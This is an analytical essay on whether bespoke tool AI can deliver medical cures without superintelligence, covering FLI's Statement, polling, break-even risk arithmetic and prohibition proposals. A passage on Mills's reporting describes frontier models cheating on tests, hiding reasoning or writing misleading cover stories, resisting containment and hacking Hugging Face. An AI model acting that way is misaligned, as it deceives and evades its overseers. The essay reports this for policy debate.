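Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, offers a clearer test than Javorsky does. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AI by its autonomy, its generality and its intelligence, and places the greatest danger where all three are high. A system that is high in only one or two can be a powerful tool, provided that people's ability to control it keeps up with its capability. Javorsky usually means a model built for one problem, which is a much smaller category:

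| System | Javorsky's usage | Aguirre's definition |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Tool | Tool: very capable, but neither general nor autonomous |
| General chatbot that answers a doctor's questions | Unclear: general, but under the doctor's control | Tool: general and capable, but with little autonomy |
| Team of general-purpose agents doing research | Not a bespoke model | Close to the line or over it, depending on how much people direct it |

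The Foresight Institute's Tool AI Pathway (August 2025) is a scenario for 2035 in which societies choose controllable tools over autonomous AGI. Like Aguirre, it emphasizes human control. The project lists Javorsky as a contributor to its companion scenario on d/acc, a movement that favors defensive and decentralized technology, but not to this one, so it isn't a guide to her own definition of tool AI.

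The difference matters because general models are starting to do biology. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* suggests that the bespoke models Javorsky favors have done more for science than chatbots because chatbots learn from text that people wrote after making discoveries, while AlphaFold learned from the observations themselves. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 agents running its general-purpose model, Claude, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Amodei expects AI to make this kind of discovery more often.

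Credit for the finding is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (October 2026) that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times (September 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

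If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents were closer to a tool used by experts than to independent researchers. A treatment is also a long way off, since nobody knew in early October what the enzymes did. The agents worked from databases that scientists had spent years building, which fits half of what Javorsky proposes. But Claude was not built for this problem, which counts against the claim that progress needs bespoke models. Her argument would be easier to defend if it were based on control, as Aguirre's is, and allowed for general models that people supervise closely.

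### Will tools become agents?

Close supervision may not last. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools because they can act without waiting for a person and can learn faster by choosing what to try next. Javorsky's own bottleneck argument gives another reason it may not last. Suppose software analyzes a case in one minute and a doctor takes nine minutes to check it. Better software can save at most one of those ten minutes, while removing the doctor saves nine. As AI improves, human checking becomes the bottleneck, so anyone who pays for the work has a reason to cut the checking.

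Breast screening shows how this could happen gradually. In the Swedish trial a radiologist still read every scan, but most scans were read once instead of twice. The obvious next way to save radiologists' time is to let software clear the low-risk scans alone. People can also stay in charge in name only, by approving whatever the software recommends. And AI can do harm without being an agent. Javorsky's roadmap cites AI note-taking software that led to inflated medical bills.

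The reply is that law can make autonomy expensive. The FDA clears medical software for a stated use, so a company would need clearance specifically for software that reads scans without a radiologist. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An injured person would have to prove the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Tools would face milder rules. A company would then have to weigh its savings on supervision against larger damages.

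Liability can also give hospitals a reason to defer to AI. If software outperforms doctors, a hospital could be sued when a doctor wrongly overrules it. Damages also deter only harms that a company could afford to pay for, which excludes the catastrophes FLI fears most. It is easier to keep AI a tool in the clinic than in the laboratory, because a company needs the FDA's permission to sell software that diagnoses patients, but not to let agents search databases or design molecules.

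## Do the arguments justify stopping the race to superintelligence?

Javorsky's risk-benefit argument, which she made to the Center for Humane Technology, is that AI tools can deliver the cures without the dangers of superintelligence, so we don't have to choose between cures and safety. If tools would deliver as much as superintelligence, and as soon, she can reach her conclusion without estimating how likely superintelligence is to cause harm. A patient would refuse a drug with a fatal side effect, however rare, if a harmless drug worked equally well. But if superintelligence would cure even a few diseases years earlier, there is a trade-off, and the size of the risk matters. Her evidence about trials and data makes a large gain less likely but doesn't rule it out.

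### Control and power

Javorsky doubts that the makers of a superintelligence could control it. She told The Austin Chronicle that the pursuit of concentrated power depends on the assumption that they could. In March 2025, she spoke on a panel about AI and power at the South by Southwest festival. The Future of Life Institute noted an interview in which she discussed how AI could worsen the concentration of power. She prefers AI that extends what people can do.

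Loss of control and concentrated power are different dangers, and reducing one can increase the other. The makers of a superintelligence gain little from owning it if nobody can control it. If they can control it, extinction becomes less likely, but they could dominate everyone else. Better safety engineering would therefore answer Javorsky's objection about loss of control, but not her objection about concentrated power.

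Later reporting supports her remarks about control. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. One cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests and so also teaches it to cheat on them. Researchers also used to catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading cover story. One researcher expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

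The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The models are not yet superintelligent, so the tests show that control is already difficult but don't show what would happen later. But the companies did not dismiss the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Amodei, whose forecast Javorsky attacks, has also written about pacing development.

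### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Javorsky's definition requires AI to outperform humans in only the vast majority of domains, so a system could meet her definition and still fall outside the Statement.

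The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The petition had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected. The list shows that the concern crosses political lines, but it can't show a scientific consensus, because people who disagree don't sign.

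The introductory paragraph of the Statement, which Javorsky's institute organized, opens with the hope that AI tools will bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Hardin (2026) writes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. One signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, wants rapid development of tools that help cure diseases. Javorsky made the same contrast between tools and superintelligence in her essay five months later.

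Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Similarly, a company can't sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective, but people don't usually call this a ban on new drugs. Russell's description fits the proposal's safety condition but not its condition of public support, which drug companies don't have to meet. FLI's own newsletter also called the proposal a ban.

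Javorsky wants the FDA to approve some drugs earlier, on weaker evidence, while her institute wants much stronger evidence before anyone builds a superintelligence. The two positions are consistent if mistakes with drugs are easier to reverse. The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, but people might not be able to switch off a system that outsmarts them.

The Statement does not cover AGI. Javorsky also criticizes the pursuit of AGI. She told IEEE Spectrum that people who promise cancer cures usually mean AGI or ASI, a "future superintelligent genie", and she contrasted both with AI that already exists. But she objected to AGI as an investment and did not propose outlawing it. Aguirre goes further and argues for tool AI instead of AGI in *Keep the Future Human*, a Future of Life Institute podcast about his essay. The difference could matter a great deal if an AGI could quickly design something more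 capable than itself.

### Do 95% of Americans oppose the race?

FLI published a poll alongside the Statement. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the research firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI's staff highlight three results in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

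- 5% want companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible.
- 73% support slow, heavily regulated development.
- 64% think that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

The 64% includes the 30% of adults who chose "never", which is stricter than the Statement's position. That leaves only about a third of adults who hold roughly the Statement's position on safety. Both groups would oppose building superintelligence now.

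Max Tegmark of FLI said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% of adults who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. But 16% wanted it either that quickly or through normal business processes, so about 11% chose normal business, which could easily include a race between competing companies. Bryson Gillette classed a separate 16% as ambiguous.

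Another question in the same poll also undermines the 95%. Among people who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development. This group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone amount to almost 6% of all adults (0.39 × 0.15). Respondents could support several approaches, and some may have agreed with whatever the interviewer proposed. Still, 64% is a much better measure of opposition than 95%.

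The poll also shows why Javorsky concentrates on cures. When the firm asked about "expert-level" AI, which is close to AGI, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, a higher share than for any other benefit.

### How much risk would earlier cures justify?

Javorsky objects to the idea that infinite benefits could justify "near-infinite risks". She is right, but people who oppose superintelligence can make the same mistake. Anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss would have to reject superintelligence if it carried any risk of extinction, however small. A useful comparison has to assign finite values to both the benefits and the risks.

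Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 10 million cancer deaths each year, five years sooner than anything else could. That would save 25 million lives. Suppose it also had a probability *p* of killing all 8 billion people. The expected deaths equal the lives saved when *p* = 25 million / 8 billion, or about 0.3%. If it would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths from all causes, it would save 150 million lives in five years, and the break-even risk would be about 1.9%. A longer delay raises both figures:

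| Years by which superintelligence speeds up the benefit | Break-even risk, half of cancer deaths | Break-even risk, half of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 7.5% |

These figures hold only if superintelligence would certainly deliver the benefit. If it had a one-in-five chance, each threshold would fall by four fifths. Counting future generations would lower the thresholds further, while counting benefits other than lives saved would raise them.

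Some experts put the risk far above every number in the table. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. That is 4 billion expected deaths, 160 times the 25 million lives saved. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds such a system this decade. These are among the more pessimistic views, and nobody can measure the risk directly. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect 8 million deaths and should prefer to save the 25 million.

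Even a high estimate of the extinction risk does not by itself justify a halt, because a halt might not remove the whole risk. Suppose the risk is 10% if companies race and 9% if they first stop for five years. The halt then saves 80 million lives in expectation, which is more than the 25 million that earlier cancer cures would save but less than the 150 million that preventing half of all deaths would save. So someone who believes the risk is 10% could still reasonably oppose the halt if they expected superintelligence to transform medicine and the halt to reduce the risk only slightly.

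The case for stopping can therefore hold even if Javorsky is wrong about cancer. On these numbers, a five-year halt would outweigh the cancer deaths if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Her medical argument matters more to someone who thinks the risk is small, or that a halt would barely change it.

### Objections about what AI can do

Superintelligence could be too weak to cure cancer and still threaten humanity, so Javorsky's argument doesn't undermine itself. Most of the obstacles she describes come from having to show that a treatment works in people without hurting them. An AI doesn't need patients or a five-year trial to break into computers or deceive its operators. For example, Mills reported that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

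The objection weakens some catastrophe scenarios. If an AI can't work out human biology by thought alone, it can't easily design a perfect biological weapon that way either. It would need experiments, which take time and which people might notice. Someone who fears superintelligence mainly because it could design such a weapon should find Javorsky's claims about biology somewhat reassuring.

Superintelligence might also bring benefits outside medicine, in energy, materials or economic growth. Javorsky concedes that AI could massively accelerate physics and mathematics, and an unreleased version of Claude has since helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. That proof was produced with a general-purpose model rather than a bespoke tool, though it did not require superintelligence. A temporary halt would delay such benefits, and people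 who die during the delay would never receive them.

Her claim that the tools approach lacks systemic risks is too strong. A model that predicts which compounds are toxic could help someone find a poison, and other biological tools could help someone make a disease more dangerous. Alongside her interview, the Center for Humane Technology recommended an earlier episode about how AI increases biological threats. Javorsky could reply that such a tool does harm only if a person misuses it, and that governments can restrict who gets it. A superintelligence able to invent cures would also have the same dangerous knowledge. Tools are probably still the safer choice, but the comparison should include their risks.

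### Would a prohibition work?

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that trying to stop the race would be futile. In 2023 FLI asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, but they carried on. The article argues that investors and armies want superintelligence too much to stop, and that if Western countries did stop, the work would move to China, rogue states or criminals. It concludes that the only protection against bad superintelligence is good superintelligence.

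A voluntary pause failed, but that is only weak evidence that a law with inspections and penalties would fail too. Criminals would also struggle to match companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, though that will get easier as computing gets cheaper. And a good superintelligence can defend people only if its makers know how to control it, which is in doubt, and if they don't, building it first is no safer than letting someone else do so.

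China is a harder problem. A prohibition that only the more careful developers obeyed could leave the less careful ones ahead and increase the risk. Harris, who signed the Statement, answers that the United States and China have already agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That agreement shows the two governments can cooperate when both see the danger. But each gave up much less than it would in a halt, which would also need far more verification.

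In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi describes a different objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball thinks stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with essentially unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. He also doesn't see how research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Tegmark replied that campaigners called for an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice.

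Tegmark's reply is enough to defend signing the Statement, since people can agree on a goal before they agree on a method, but it doesn't show that a workable method exists. Ball's point about research is harder to answer, because scientists may be unable to agree that a superintelligence would be safe without building systems close to one. Zvi suggested that developers should have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most technologies, rather than prove safety. He also noted that people who think superintelligence is far off should expect to lose little from a prohibition for years, though that reply was stronger in October 2025 than it is now.

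### Proposals in 2026

Campaigners have since tried to fill in the details. FLI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders were among the groups that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Ekō, another endorser, is collecting signatures for what appears to be the same text in *Say No To Reckless AI*. The text repeats the Statement's two conditions and adds rules for less capable systems. Developers would have to include an off-switch, and could not build AI that copies itself, improves itself without human involvement or resists shutdown. These rules are easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors can test for specific behaviors without deciding how intelligent a system is.

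The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever. They propose a slowdown that the United States and China would verify, while several companies in several countries advance gradually. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The plan addresses the objection about rivals more directly than the Statement does, but it depends on a deal the two governments haven't made. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says it is still worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

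Others want governments to act at once. In September 2026, Miotti (2026) urged them not to wait for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

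The magazine Reason criticized the bill as too broad in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). If Reason is right, the bill could take away general-purpose models that doctors and scientists already use, which would conflict with Javorsky's call for more investment in existing AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not affect programs that read mammograms or predict toxicity.
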